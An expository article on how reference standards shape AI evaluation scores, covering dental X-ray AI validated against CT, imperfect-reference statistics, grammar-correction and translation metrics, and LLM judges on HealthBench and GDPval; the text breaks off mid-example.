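Researchers can check for inflammation around the roots of teeth without relying only on expert opinion, because the inflammation destroys bone and a pathologist can find it in tissue. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reports that, in jaws from human cadavers, readers of a single ordinary digital X-ray found 27% of the cases that tissue samples confirmed, while readers of a cone-beam CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray, found 89%. Yet of the 44 AI studies in the review, 33 used experts' readings of the same images the AI received as their reference, and one didn't disclose its reference. Only six used an independent reference suited to detecting existing disease; five of these used CT and one used tissue.

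The review points to a commercial product, Diagnocat, that researchers have tested both ways. Issa, Jaber and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Periapical Periodontitis*, compared it with two people reading the same X-rays in Poznań, and it scored a sensitivity of 92.3%. Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci (2025), in *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs*, compared it with CT scans in London, and it scored 47.9%. The reference was far from the only difference:

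| | Poznań | London |
|---|---|---|
| Teeth | 60, on 20 X-rays | 339, on 334 X-rays |
| Which teeth | Permanent teeth on clear X-rays of adults | Teeth about to have a first root canal treatment, 96% of them molars |
| Reference | One expert and one trainee reading the same X-rays | Two endodontists reading CT scans |
| What counted as disease | Any dark area at the root tip | A dark area at least twice as wide as the normal gap around the root |
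| Diseased teeth found | 12 of 13 | 58 of 121 |
| Specificity | 97.9% | 95.4% |

The CT scans may not account for the whole 44-point gap. Molars are hard to read because their roots overlap in a flat image, and the two studies followed different conventions about how large a dark area must be to count. There were also only 13 diseased teeth in Poznań, so the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 67% to 99%.

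The London results allow a cleaner comparison, because two other endodontists read the same plain X-rays as the AI. They flagged 84 teeth, and the published counts imply that the AI flagged 57 of those. If Allihaibi and colleagues had used these readings as the reference, they would have reported a sensitivity of 68% instead of 48%. Both calculations use the same teeth, X-rays and AI answers, so the change of reference accounts for those 20 points. The remaining 24 points of the gap between London and Poznań must come from the other differences or from chance.

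The London counts also show why the AI scores better when judged against readers of plain X-rays than against CT. The readers missed 42 of the 121 lesions that the CT scans showed, and the AI missed 41 of the same 42. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed about 22 lesions. Many of the missed lesions were probably invisible on a flat image, to a person or to software trained on people's labels. The AI's cautious reporting threshold also matters. When the researchers lowered it from 50% to 30% likelihood, the AI's sensitivity against CT rose to 70.3%, but its specificity fell to 78.0%.

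A weak reference can also make a good result look bad. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence in detecting periapical lesions*, Albochi, Kamel and colleagues (2026) had the AI system Diagnocat read CT scans of 177 teeth and compared its answers with both CT readings and plain X-ray readings. Its specificity was 93.4% against the CT readings and 71.4% against the plain X-ray readings.Verified against the plain X-ray readings, 32 of its findings counted as false alarms, but the CT readers had confirmed 27 of them. Whether a reference is independent depends on what the AI was given. Here the CT readings were not an independent test, because the experts looked at the same scans as the AI and could have made the same mistakes.

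### How errors in the reference change the score

Suppose a disease has prevalence p, the test has sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, and the reference has sensitivity Se_R and specificity Sp_R. If the test and the reference make their errors independently of each other, among both the ill and the healthy, then

apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × Se_R + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp_R)] / [p × Se_R + (1 − p)(1 − Sp_R)]

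The denominator is the share of people who have a positive result on the reference, whether or not they are ill. The numerator is the share who have a positive result on both the reference and the test.

In a hypothetical group of 20,000 people, 10% are ill. A test that is 95% sensitive and 95% specific is scored against a reference that is 80% sensitive and 99% specific. The reference correctly labels 1,600 of the 2,000 ill people as ill and wrongly labels 180 of the 18,000 healthy people as ill, for a total of 1,780. The test flags 95% of the 1,600 (1,520) and 5% of the 180 (9). Its apparent sensitivity is 1,529 out of 1,780, or 86%, although its real sensitivity is 95%.

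This drop in apparent sensitivity comes from the 180 healthy people whom the reference called ill, most of whom the test correctly cleared. The 400 ill people whom the reference missed lower the apparent specificity to 93%, because the test flags 380 of them and each counts as a false alarm. Researchers who know the reference's own sensitivity and specificity can work backwards to the test's true figures, and *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares methods for doing so.

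Such corrections fail if they wrongly assume that the test's errors are independent of the reference's. In the example, the errors could instead overlap as much as possible, with the test and the reference each exactly as accurate as before. The test would then flag all 1,600 ill people whom the reference found and 300 of the 400 it missed, which is still 95% of the ill. Its 900 false alarms, still 5% of the healthy, would include all 180 of the reference's. The test's apparent sensitivity would rise from 86% to 100% (1,780 out of 1,780) because their errors overlap.

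Even a less extreme overlap in errors can inflate a test's apparent accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the example of a test that finds 80% of cases, judged against a reference that finds only 50% but has no false positives. The test's apparent sensitivity is the correct 80% if the two make errors independently, but it rises to 96% if their results among the ill have a correlation of 0.4.

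The dental review applies this reasoning to an AI that only imitates its human labellers. If the AI agrees with 90% of their positive labels, and the labellers find 27% of the disease, then the AI finds about 26% of it. The review presents this as a scenario, since no one knows whether real products behave that way. The London counts allow a rough check. The readers found 65% of the lesions, and the AI flagged 68% of the teeth they flagged and 4% of those they cleared. At those rates, a pure imitator would have a sensitivity of 0.68 × 0.65 + 0.04 × 0.35, or about 46%. The AI's actual sensitivity was 48%, so imitation describes it well, though this is only one product in one hospital trust.

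### Estimating accuracy without a perfect test

If no test is good enough to serve as the reference, statisticians can use a latent class model. It treats each patient's true condition as unknown and estimates the accuracy of several imperfect tests from the pattern of their results. With three yes-or-no tests, for example, the share of patients who test positive on all three should be

p × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − Sp₃)

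Three tests can produce eight patterns of results, and each has a formula like this one. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Fitting the model means finding the values that best reproduce the observed shares. Two tests wouldn't be enough, because they provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

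Multiplying the sensitivities is valid only if the tests err independently given the patient's true condition. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why they often don't. Tests may work in similar ways, for instance by measuring the same substance in the blood, and every test may detect severe cases more easily than mild ones.

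An AI and two dentists reading the same X-ray badly violate the assumption that their errors are independent. If thick bone hides a lesion, all three will report no lesion, as they would for a healthy tooth, so their answers give the statistical model no evidence of disease. In the London study, the AI and the readers of plain X-rays together found 80 of the 121 lesions seen on CT. If those 80 were counted as all the disease, the readers would appear to have a sensitivity of 99% and the AI 73%. Measured against CT, the figures were 65% and 48%.

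Statisticians can add terms to the model for errors that tests share, but three tests provide only enough data to estimate the model without those terms. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that many different answers may then fit the data equally well. Adding a test that goes wrong for different reasons helps more. For teeth, the review suggests taking CT scans of only some patients, chosen by a known rule, and correcting the results for the rest. This costs less than scanning everyone, and it can reveal lesions that no reader of a plain X-ray would find.

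### Why the calculations need a fact behind the labels

Both the formula and the latent class model contain p, the share of people who are really ill. This makes sense for inflammation at the root of a tooth, which is present or absent regardless of what anyone records. But whether a deposit one and a half disc diameters from the centre of vision calls for a referral depends on a limit set by convention, so p makes no sense there. A sharper camera would measure the distance better, but it could not show whether the limit should be one diameter or two.

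Suppose that, of 10,000 photographs, 100 have a deposit within one disc diameter and another 200 have their nearest deposit between one and two. Two graders measure every distance perfectly, but the first refers patients with a deposit within one diameter and the second refers those with a deposit within two. The first grader has a sensitivity of 33% when scored against the two-diameter rule, and only 100 of the second grader's 300 referrals are correct under the one-diameter rule. Neither grader has made an error, so there is no error rate to put into the formula.

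A latent class model fitted to labels from several graders with different limits would still produce the two groups that best explained the labels, along with each grader's "accuracy" at sorting patients into them. If most of the graders used the same diameter limit, the groups would probably match that limit because it was the most common. The same problem arises with diseases that a committee defines by criteria, such as sepsis, and with ratings of answers when several are acceptable.

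Sometimes researchers can replace the question with one that has a factual answer. The deposits are only a stand-in for swelling, which optical coherence tomography, a cross-sectional scan of the retina, can show directly. Krause and colleagues recommend including it in future reference standards. With such scans, a screening programme could count how many swollen retinas each distance rule detects and how many patients without swelling it refers. The programme would still have to decide how many unnecessary referrals to accept for each case found.

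## Grammar correction and translation: many acceptable answers

No test can show how a language learner's clumsy sentence should read. People who correct learners' writing follow two conventions. Minimal correction changes only what is ungrammatical, while fluency correction rewrites the sentence until it sounds natural.

In *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (2016), Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues show a minimal and a fluent correction of a learner's sentence, "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance." The minimal correction only changes "shorten" to "shortened." The fluent correction is "From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us."

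Most benchmarks for grammar correction score edits. Software lists the changes that turn the learner's sentence into the system's output and looks for each one in the reference. Precision is the share of the system's edits that the reference also contains, and recall is the share of the reference's edits that the system made. The usual score, F0.5, is a weighted mean of the two:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

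The formula gives precision more weight because the makers of learner benchmarks consider a wrong suggestion worse than a missed error, as *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains.

The minimal correction above makes one edit. The fluent one makes four, changing "scope" to "perspective", "shorten" to "shortened", and "our" to "the", and adding "between us".

| System's output | F0.5 against the minimal reference | F0.5 against the fluent reference |
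|---|---|---|
| Minimal correction | 1.00 | 0.63 (precision 100%, recall 25%) |
| Fluent correction | 0.29 (precision 25%, recall 100%) | 1.00 |

The mismatch lowers the fluent system's score more than the minimal system's. If precision and recall had equal weight, both mismatched scores would be 0.40, so the choice of formula favours minimal correction. A fluent correction can also score badly against a fluent reference. "From this point of view, social media has brought us closer together" is good English, but it shares no edit with either reference, so it scores zero, the same as leaving the sentence unchanged.

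The line between minimal and fluent correction is also uncertain. Masciolini, Caines and colleagues (2025), in *The MultiGEC-2025 Shared Task on Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction at NLP4CALL*, print both corrections of a learner's letter to a sick friend. The minimal one keeps "how many weeks are you in bed?", although many teachers would mark the tense as a clear error. The fluent one corrects the tense but also changes "sorry to hear about you" to "sorry to hear about your illness", which is a sensible guess, though the learner had not mentioned an illness.

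### Ten annotators and fifty essays

Even people who follow the same instructions correct the same text differently. Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, had ten native speakers of British English correct 50 essays by students in Singapore, taken from the test set of the CoNLL-2014 competition. Many of the ten had a background in teaching, proofreading or linguistics, and two had written the official references for the test set. The instructions were to highlight the smallest piece of text that was wrong and supply a correction.

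The ten annotators each made between 2,391 and 5,560 edits. No two of them corrected the whole of one student's sentence in the same way. The sentence began with "To put it in the nutshell". Eight annotators changed "the" to "a", and two of those also cut "To put it". One replaced the phrase with "In summary", and one left it alone.

The competition's winning system scored 30.7% against one annotator and 23.7% against another. Its precision was 40% against the annotator who made the most changes and 25% against the one who made the fewest, who was one of the two official annotators. Precision was higher against the first because an annotator who changes more is more likely to have made any given edit.

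Bryant and Ng then scored the annotators against each other, crediting the closest reference for each sentence.

| Number of references | Average human F0.5 | Winning system's F0.5 | System as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.9% | 28.2% | 61% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 37.8% | 67% |
| 9 | 72.6% | 53.5% | 74% |

A score of 100% is therefore an unreasonable target, and Bryant and Ng proposed reporting the ratio in the last column instead. They describe the winning system as performing 73% as reliably as a human. The ratio is easier to interpret than the raw score, but it also depends on the number of references, and would have been 61% with a single reference. The ranking of the top three systems, by contrast, stayed the same with anywhere from one to nine references. It changed only when the researchers used ten essays instead of 50, and then only for second and third place.

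The annotators agreed most where English has a firm rule. Against nine references, they scored almost 90% on noun number and on subject-verb agreement. They scored far lower on word choice and word order, where a sentence can have many good versions.

### The argument for fluency

Sakaguchi and colleagues argued that the field had the wrong goal. They said that marking and labelling each error pushes annotators towards small, easily named mistakes and leaves the corrected text with sentences that no native speaker would write.

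They collected eight new corrections for nearly all of the 1,312 sentences in the same essays. Experts and screened online workers each wrote two minimal and two fluent versions. The minimal versions made about two changes per sentence, while the experts' fluent versions made about four and the online workers' about seven. Two experts wrote identical text for 39% of sentences under the minimal instructions and 15% under the fluent ones, so fluent references are even less likely to match a good answer.

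Other online workers then ranked the versions of 300 sentences by grammar and faithfulness to the original meaning. The two kinds of fluent correction statistically tied for first. The competition's official corrections were third, followed by the experts' minimal versions, the online workers' minimal versions and, far behind, the uncorrected sentences.

Some of the fluent versions changed the original substantially. A student had written that it is sometimes hard to find out whether one has a hereditary disease. An online worker's rewrite said it was hard to find out if one has "a genetic predisposition to disease", which is a different claim. The ranking shows that readers generally liked the rewrites, but that doesn't mean each one kept the original meaning.

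The researchers also tested which combination of references and metric best reproduced an expert ranking of the competition's 12 systems. Two expert fluent references with GLEU did best, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the same order. GLEU rewards word sequences shared with the reference and penalises those that the system kept from the original but the reference changed. With expert minimal references, GLEU reached 0.79. The competition's edit-based metric did slightly better with minimal references (0.78) than with fluent ones (0.76).

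These differences are too small to show which convention makes the better reference. The 2014 systems made only about one change per sentence, so none of them wrote in the fluent style. Because they all followed the same convention, the choice of convention for the references could hardly change how they ranked.

### What happened when systems began to rewrite

Language models made the choice of convention matter because, when simply asked to correct a text, they also change sentences that were already grammatical. Researchers call this over-correction, but the changes are excessive only under the minimal-edit convention. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reduces them by comparing several outputs and keeping only the edits that enough of them share.

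Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, asked three native speakers to rank corrections of the same student essays. The candidates included 11 specialised systems, the language model GPT-3.5, and two expert corrections from Sakaguchi and colleagues' collection, one fluent and one minimal. The fluent expert correction ranked first, GPT-3.5 second and the minimal expert correction fifth. The top two were the same when the annotators judged individual edits instead of whole sentences.

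The usual metrics gave very different results. The table shows how closely each metric's scores followed the human ratings. A negative figure means the metric tended to give lower scores to systems that people rated higher.

| Metric | Without the two fluent sets | With the expert fluent version and GPT-3.5 | Same, with 14 extra references |
|---|---|---|---|
| M², which scores edits | 0.79 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
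| ERRANT, which scores edits | 0.70 | −0.50 | −0.46 |
| GLEU | 0.85 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| SOME, trained on human ratings, without references | 0.89 | 0.93 | – |

Two of the 14 candidates were enough to turn three of the correlations negative, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how the metrics rank the other 12. But people liked those two best. Adding 11 minimal and three fluent references barely helped the edit-based metrics. Using several references had worked much better for podcast transcripts, where a word usually has only two or three acceptable forms. A sentence can have hundreds of fluent rewrites, so three fluent references will rarely include the one a system produced.

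Newer models can follow the minimal-edit convention if the prompt explains it. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, first asked models to fix "all grammatical and spelling errors". They then told the models to make minimal edits, added eight examples and a list of 25 error types, and sent 15 sentences at a time. Finally, they used instructions tuned for each company's models. The table gives F0.5 scores, in percent, on the 2014 essays.

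| Model | Plain request | Minimal-edit instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.8 | 66.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 48.3 | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 65.5 |

Claude leads Gemini by more than 12 points with the plain request, but Gemini leads by just over one with tuned instructions. Most of Claude's original lead therefore came from how it interpreted an ambiguous request. On BEA-2019, a second benchmark of learners' writing, the tuned instructions brought Gemini to 78.3%, within 0.4 points of the model retrained for the task in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*.

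All three tuned scores on the 2014 essays are also well above the 56.7% that Bryant and Ng's annotators averaged against two references. This suggests that the models now reproduce the official annotators' habits more closely than other trained people do. It doesn't show that the models correct better than the annotators, because the human figure averages over every pair of annotators while the benchmark uses one particular pair, and the models may have seen the public references in training.

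Karpo and Chernodub collected no human ratings, so they can't say whether readers preferred the higher-scoring output. An automatic fluency score suggests readers might not have. The fluency score was highest when the models received one sentence at a time and fell almost steadily as the batches grew, because the models corrected less of the awkward phrasing.

### Comparing the reference with the output

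Showing judges both the system's answer and the reference is a direct way to find out whether a benchmark has marked good answers wrong. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, using 1,730 corrections on which a retrained GPT-4o differed from the reference. Two language models judged each pair, and two people decided the cases where the models disagreed, which were 36% of the total. In the final verdicts, GPT-4o's correction was better in 36% of cases, the reference was better in 26%, and the two were equally good in 38%.

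So 74% of the supposed errors were at least as good as the reference. The share of ties depended on the judge. Based on the published percentages, the people called about two-thirds of their cases equal, while the language models did so in about a fifth of the cases they settled themselves. The people had the harder cases, which may explain part of the difference. A benchmark can't assume that its reference is the better answer. *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that training data for new metrics should count a reference as preferred only if someone has compared it with the alternative.

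Changing the metric can also change which model scores higher. Labib and colleagues found that the retrained GPT-4o beat the ordinary version by 20 points on ERRANT but lost to it by 17 points on Scribendi, a metric that needs no reference. They attribute this to Scribendi's penalty for extensive changes, but such a penalty should lower the score of a model that rewrites freely. A more likely cause is that Scribendi gives higher scores to corrections that make the text more predictable to a language model, which fluent rewriting tends to do. As Masciolini and colleagues point out, a system could get a perfect Scribendi score by making every text slightly smoother without fixing all the errors.

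Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, trained a metric called SURE to avoid both problems. It uses only the learner's sentence and the correction. When people compared a rewriting system with a traditional one, SURE matched their choice in 73% of cases and ERRANT in 40%. When both systems were traditional, the figures were 60% and 54%.

SURE doesn't use a reference, but it still reflects a convention through its training data. It was trained on 2,400 pairs of corrections for which three language models had unanimously picked the better one, based partly on whether the sentence sounded natural as well as being grammatical. Adding deliberate rewrites to the training pairs improved SURE's ranking of whole systems, but lowered its agreement with one of the two sets of human judgments on individual sentences by 1.7 points.

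Masciolini and colleagues' competition, which covered 12 European languages, made the convention more explicit by having one track for minimal correction, ranked by ERRANT, and another for fluent correction, ranked by Scribendi. Only two of the four teams entered the fluency track. One won both tracks with two versions of the same model, and the other submitted identical output to both. Even the fluency track limited rewriting, because Scribendi gives the lowest score to any text that departs too far from the original.

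### What a teacher needs and what a writer needs

The case for minimal correction comes from teaching. *When Less is More*, a post from CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University, describes a student who gets back a well-written paragraph that they didn't write and can't fully understand. The post cites the Noticing Hypothesis, which holds that people tend to learn a form when they consciously notice it. A student can easily notice one changed verb ending, but if the whole sentence has changed, they can't tell which changes were necessary and may meet vocabulary far above their level.

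A job applicant has different needs, because "From this scope, social media has shortened our distance" would still make a poor impression on an employer. A writer who can't tell that the sentence sounds wrong won't fix it without help. Sakaguchi and colleagues add that learners ultimately want to sound fluent, which includes knowing when to break a rule.

The human rankings are weaker evidence for fluent correction than they seem. The judges, who were native speakers or online workers in the United States, compared finished texts, so their rankings show which text reads better. A teacher could agree with every ranking and still give students the minimal version. To test the teacher's claim, researchers would need to give some students minimal corrections and others fluent ones, then count the errors in their later essays.

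For a writer, though, the low scores of rewriting systems on minimal references are misleading, and the human rankings are much better evidence. Benchmark designers who specify the intended user can choose between these two measures, and a product can offer both a polished text to send and marked errors to study.

### Translations that stay close to the source

Translation has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a translator chooses every word. Its best-known automatic metric, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a system's output shares with one or more reference translations. BLEU works poorly for grammar correction. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that it scored the students' uncorrected sentences above every system's output, because most of a learner's words also appear in the reference.

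In translation, BLEU's results depend on how closely the reference follows the original. One translator might keep much of the German word order in "Gestern habe ich im Supermarkt meinen alten Lehrer getroffen" and write "Yesterday I met my old teacher in the supermarket," while another might write "I bumped into my old teacher at the supermarket yesterday." The table shows the share of each system's two-word sequences that appear in each reference.

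| System's output | Close reference | Free reference |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday I met my former teacher in the supermarket | 75% | 13% |
| I ran into my old teacher at the supermarket yesterday | 33% | 78% |

Both outputs are good translations. If most references stay close to the source, systems that copy its structure will match them more often than systems that write more natural English. Translators do tend to stay close to the source, which produces a recognisable style that researchers call translationese.

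To test a remedy, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, had linguists paraphrase the existing references for an English-to-German test set as much as possible while keeping the meaning. BLEU scores fell steeply because systems rarely produced the same unusual wording. But the scores matched human judgments of the systems better than before, including for systems whose more natural output had scored too low against the standard references. A match with a heavily paraphrased reference is less likely to come from copying the source.

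They also found that giving BLEU several references did not improve its agreement with human judgments of high-quality translations. An extra reference that is also in translationese mostly adds more ways to reward the same style. Paraphrasing the references helped because it changed their style, but it also introduced a new convention, since clients would not normally ask a translator to reword a text as much as possible.

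### Marking errors instead of matching references

The organisers of WMT, the main annual translation competition, increasingly use people who mark errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, professional translators read the source and the output, highlight each error, and give it a type and a severity. The score is the sum of the penalties for these errors. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Experts, Errors, and Context* to re-evaluate systems from the 2020 competition, and got a ranking quite different from the one based on online workers' ratings. In 2024, WMT's main human evaluation used a lighter version, in which annotators mark errors as major or minor and then give an overall score. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest trying error marking for grammar correction too.

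Error marking solves the main problem with references, because both translations of the supermarket sentence can get a perfect score. It takes more work, since people have to read the output of every new system, whereas a reference can be reused. Error marking also has its own conventions.

The penalty for each type of error is one such convention. The 2021 scheme assigned five penalty points to most major errors and one to most minor ones. A translation with one major error then scores worse than a translation with four minor errors, with five penalty points against four. If the penalty for a major error were three points, the order would reverse. A hospital translating dosage instructions might want a penalty far higher than five.

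Annotators also need a rule for where an error begins and ends. Bryant and Ng describe a study by Lommel and colleagues in which annotators saw "had go". Some marked only "go" as wrong, while others marked both words. They agreed about the mistake, but software that checks whether they marked the same words would record a disagreement.

Annotators can disagree about whether awkward phrasing is an error. If a translation is accurate and grammatical but follows its German source too closely, one annotator may mark a minor fault of style and another may mark nothing. Written guidelines can make their answers consistent, but whoever writes the guidelines must choose how natural a translation has to sound. Sakaguchi and colleagues made a similar choice when they wrote two sets of instructions for correcting the same essays.

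## Chatbot answers graded against expert ratings

A chatbot's answer to a medical question can be several paragraphs long, and no single reference text could cover all the good answers. Translation competitions have errors marked by hand, but many benchmark makers avoid that work by using experts only at the start. The experts write criteria for a good answer or rate a sample of answers, and a language model then grades answers in large numbers. Researchers call this model a judge or a grader and test it by comparing its ratings with the experts', so the experts' ratings become the reference for the judge and, indirectly, for every system it scores.

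### HealthBench and its physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a member of the public or a health professional. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, about ten per conversation, according to The National Law Review's *HealthBench*. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful content. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks which criteria each reply meets.

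Suppose a reply can earn 20 points, seven of them for asking the patient for missing information. It meets every other criterion and ends with "Let me know if you have other symptoms." A physician who counts that as asking would give it all 20 points, while one who expects a direct question would give it 13, or 65%.

To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians mark replies as well. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion, and most received judgments from two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, only about a third less often than chance would predict. They answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people who did that at random would disagree in about 35% of cases.

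A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the physicians' judgments, so the published comparison uses macro F1. This measure combines precision and recall with equal weight, separately for "met" and "not met", and averages the two results. The grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, and physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation. On this evidence, the model agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does.

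That result covers only 34 criteria that recur across conversations, so it is weak evidence about the tens of thousands written for a single conversation. It also concerns whether a reply meets a criterion, not whether the criterion belongs on the list. Two physicians can agree that a reply never tells a patient with back pain to see a doctor, but disagree about whether it should have. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a suggestion by Mutisya and colleagues to base such benchmarks on clinical guidelines, identified by version and date, instead of expert opinion. Guidelines also embody conventions, but a reader could at least see which convention the benchmark had adopted.

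A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, keeps the physician-written criteria and uses the newer GPT-5.4 as its grader. It also subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so a 4,000-character reply loses about six points out of 100. The penalty stops models from gaining points by mentioning everything, but it also builds in a preference for shorter replies, and a clinician who wanted a full explanation might choose a smaller penalty.

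### Where the physicians' disagreement came from

Borgohain and Mariathas found that removing the votes of seven outlier physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Disagreement rates did not differ significantly between medical specialties after correction for multiple comparisons. They varied somewhat more by type of criterion, from 19% of cases about hedging to 30% of cases about asking for context.

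In their statistical model, differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in ratings and differences between criteria for 15.8%. They interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise in how physicians judge particular cases. This overstates the noise because the model has no term for the case, so the remainder also includes differences between good replies that both physicians marked "met" and bad ones that both marked "not met". Physicians split on 22.5% of cases, so disagreement can make up only about 60% of the total variation. Most of that disagreement has no known cause.

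### GDPval and the professional's own work

Some benchmarks use a professional's finished work as the reference. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, such as preparing revenue forecasts for a retailer. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task would take an expert about seven hours. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

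Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested, with work that the experts rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Newer models have replaced all seven, so the win rates are now mainly of historical interest. The data on how far the experts agreed are more useful here. Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score H of 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts judging the same work,

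agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two experts get an agreement score of 0 for a comparison if they choose opposite winners, and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. Average agreement was 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between an expert and an automated grader built on GPT-5.

The small five-point gap is hard to interpret because the agreement expected by chance depends on the model under test. If a model wins half its comparisons and there are no ties, two experts who judge at random will agree 50% of the time. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Two experts who each picked its work at random that often would agree 78% of the time, because both would usually pick the human's. Agreement should therefore fall as models approach the professionals' level, even if the experts are just as careful. Patwardhan and colleagues did find the highest agreement for the weakest models.

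An agreement statistic that corrects for chance would help. The researchers say that the usual ones, such as Krippendorff's alpha, are less directly applicable because the scores are ordered. But alpha has a version for ordered ratings, which Caban (2026) recommends for this kind of data in *Measurement Without Validity*. Caban surveyed 55 publications on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement. Caban chose the publications for prominence and relevance, not at random, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

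The automated grader also agreed with experts less on capable OpenAI models than on other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that language models tend to favour their own output. The grader's rankings of rival companies' products could therefore be biased even if its average agreement with experts looked acceptable. The human comparisons weren't perfectly blind, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

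The experts' verdicts also depend on how they weigh different qualities. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. A firm that sends slides to clients might reasonably rank the two differently from one that checks tax calculations. GPT-5's win rate rose by five points when the researchers gave it a long prompt, mostly about checking its formatting, and let it choose the best of several attempts.

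When GPT-5's work lost to a professional's, it wasn't necessarily bad. Other experts reviewed the losing work and rated it "bad" or "catastrophic" in about 29% of their ratings. In another 23%, they thought the model's work was better, contradicting the first expert. Most often, they found it usable but weaker than the professional's, so a client who only needed usable work would count many of these losses as successes.

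### What a forced choice leaves out

In both benchmarks, an expert can find more than one rating reasonable. GDPval lets experts call a tie, but HealthBench's physicians had to answer "met" or "not met". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this a forced choice in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They propose a response set instead, in which the rater ticks every rating that seems reasonable.

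Suppose two groups of ten physicians rate whether a reply that says "see someone if this gets worse" meets the criterion "clearly advise seeing a doctor". In group A, everyone is sure of their answer. In group B, eight physicians could defend either answer, and when forced to choose, four pick yes and four pick no.

| Number of physicians | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "met" is reasonable | 6 | 2 |
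| Only "not met" is reasonable | 4 | 0 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 8 |
| Forced choice: "met" | 6 | 6 |
| Forced choice: "not met" | 4 | 4 |
| "Not met" is in the response set | 4 | 8 |

The forced choices in both groups split six to four. Suppose a hospital wants to withhold any reply that at least half of its physicians could reasonably mark "not met". It would show this reply to patients if its physicians were like group A and withhold it if they were like group B. The hospital can't tell from the forced choices alone which group it has.

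An earlier version of the work, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, sets out the mathematics. For each item, let θ* be the share of raters who hold each possible response set when they work carefully. The forced choices that researchers observe are then

O = F(Eθ\*)

The error matrix E gives the chance that a rater who holds one response set carelessly reports another. The forced-choice matrix F gives the chance that a rater picks each option from the set they have in mind. Without errors, 60% of group B choose "met", made up of the 20% who have only "met" in mind and half of the 80% who have both answers in mind. If a tenth of the undecided physicians overlook the case for "not met", the share with both answers in mind falls to 72% and the share with only "met" rises to 28%. The share choosing "met" then rises to 28%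 plus half of 72%, or 64%.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no errors, researchers can recover θ\* from the forced choices only when the task has an option for each possible response set. With "met" and "not met", that would mean adding a third option, such as "either", and telling raters always to use it when both answers seem reasonable. Collecting more forced choices doesn't help, because a thousand physicians like group A and a thousand like group B would still both split 60 to 40.

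The model assumes that all raters of an item have the same error rates and break ties in the same proportions. Physicians probably differ, since a cautious one may choose "not met" whenever in doubt. These differences make it even harder to infer response sets from forced choices.

### How the usual check can pick the worse judge

Language models also have to choose when either rating is reasonable, and they may choose differently from people. Suppose that 60 of 100 replies have one clearly correct rating, and that either rating is reasonable for the other 40. Physicians rate all 40 "met". Judge A agrees with the physicians about which ratings are reasonable for all 100 replies, but rates the 40 open ones "not met". Judge B gets 20 of the 60 clear replies wrong and treats "met" as the only reasonable rating for the 40 open ones.

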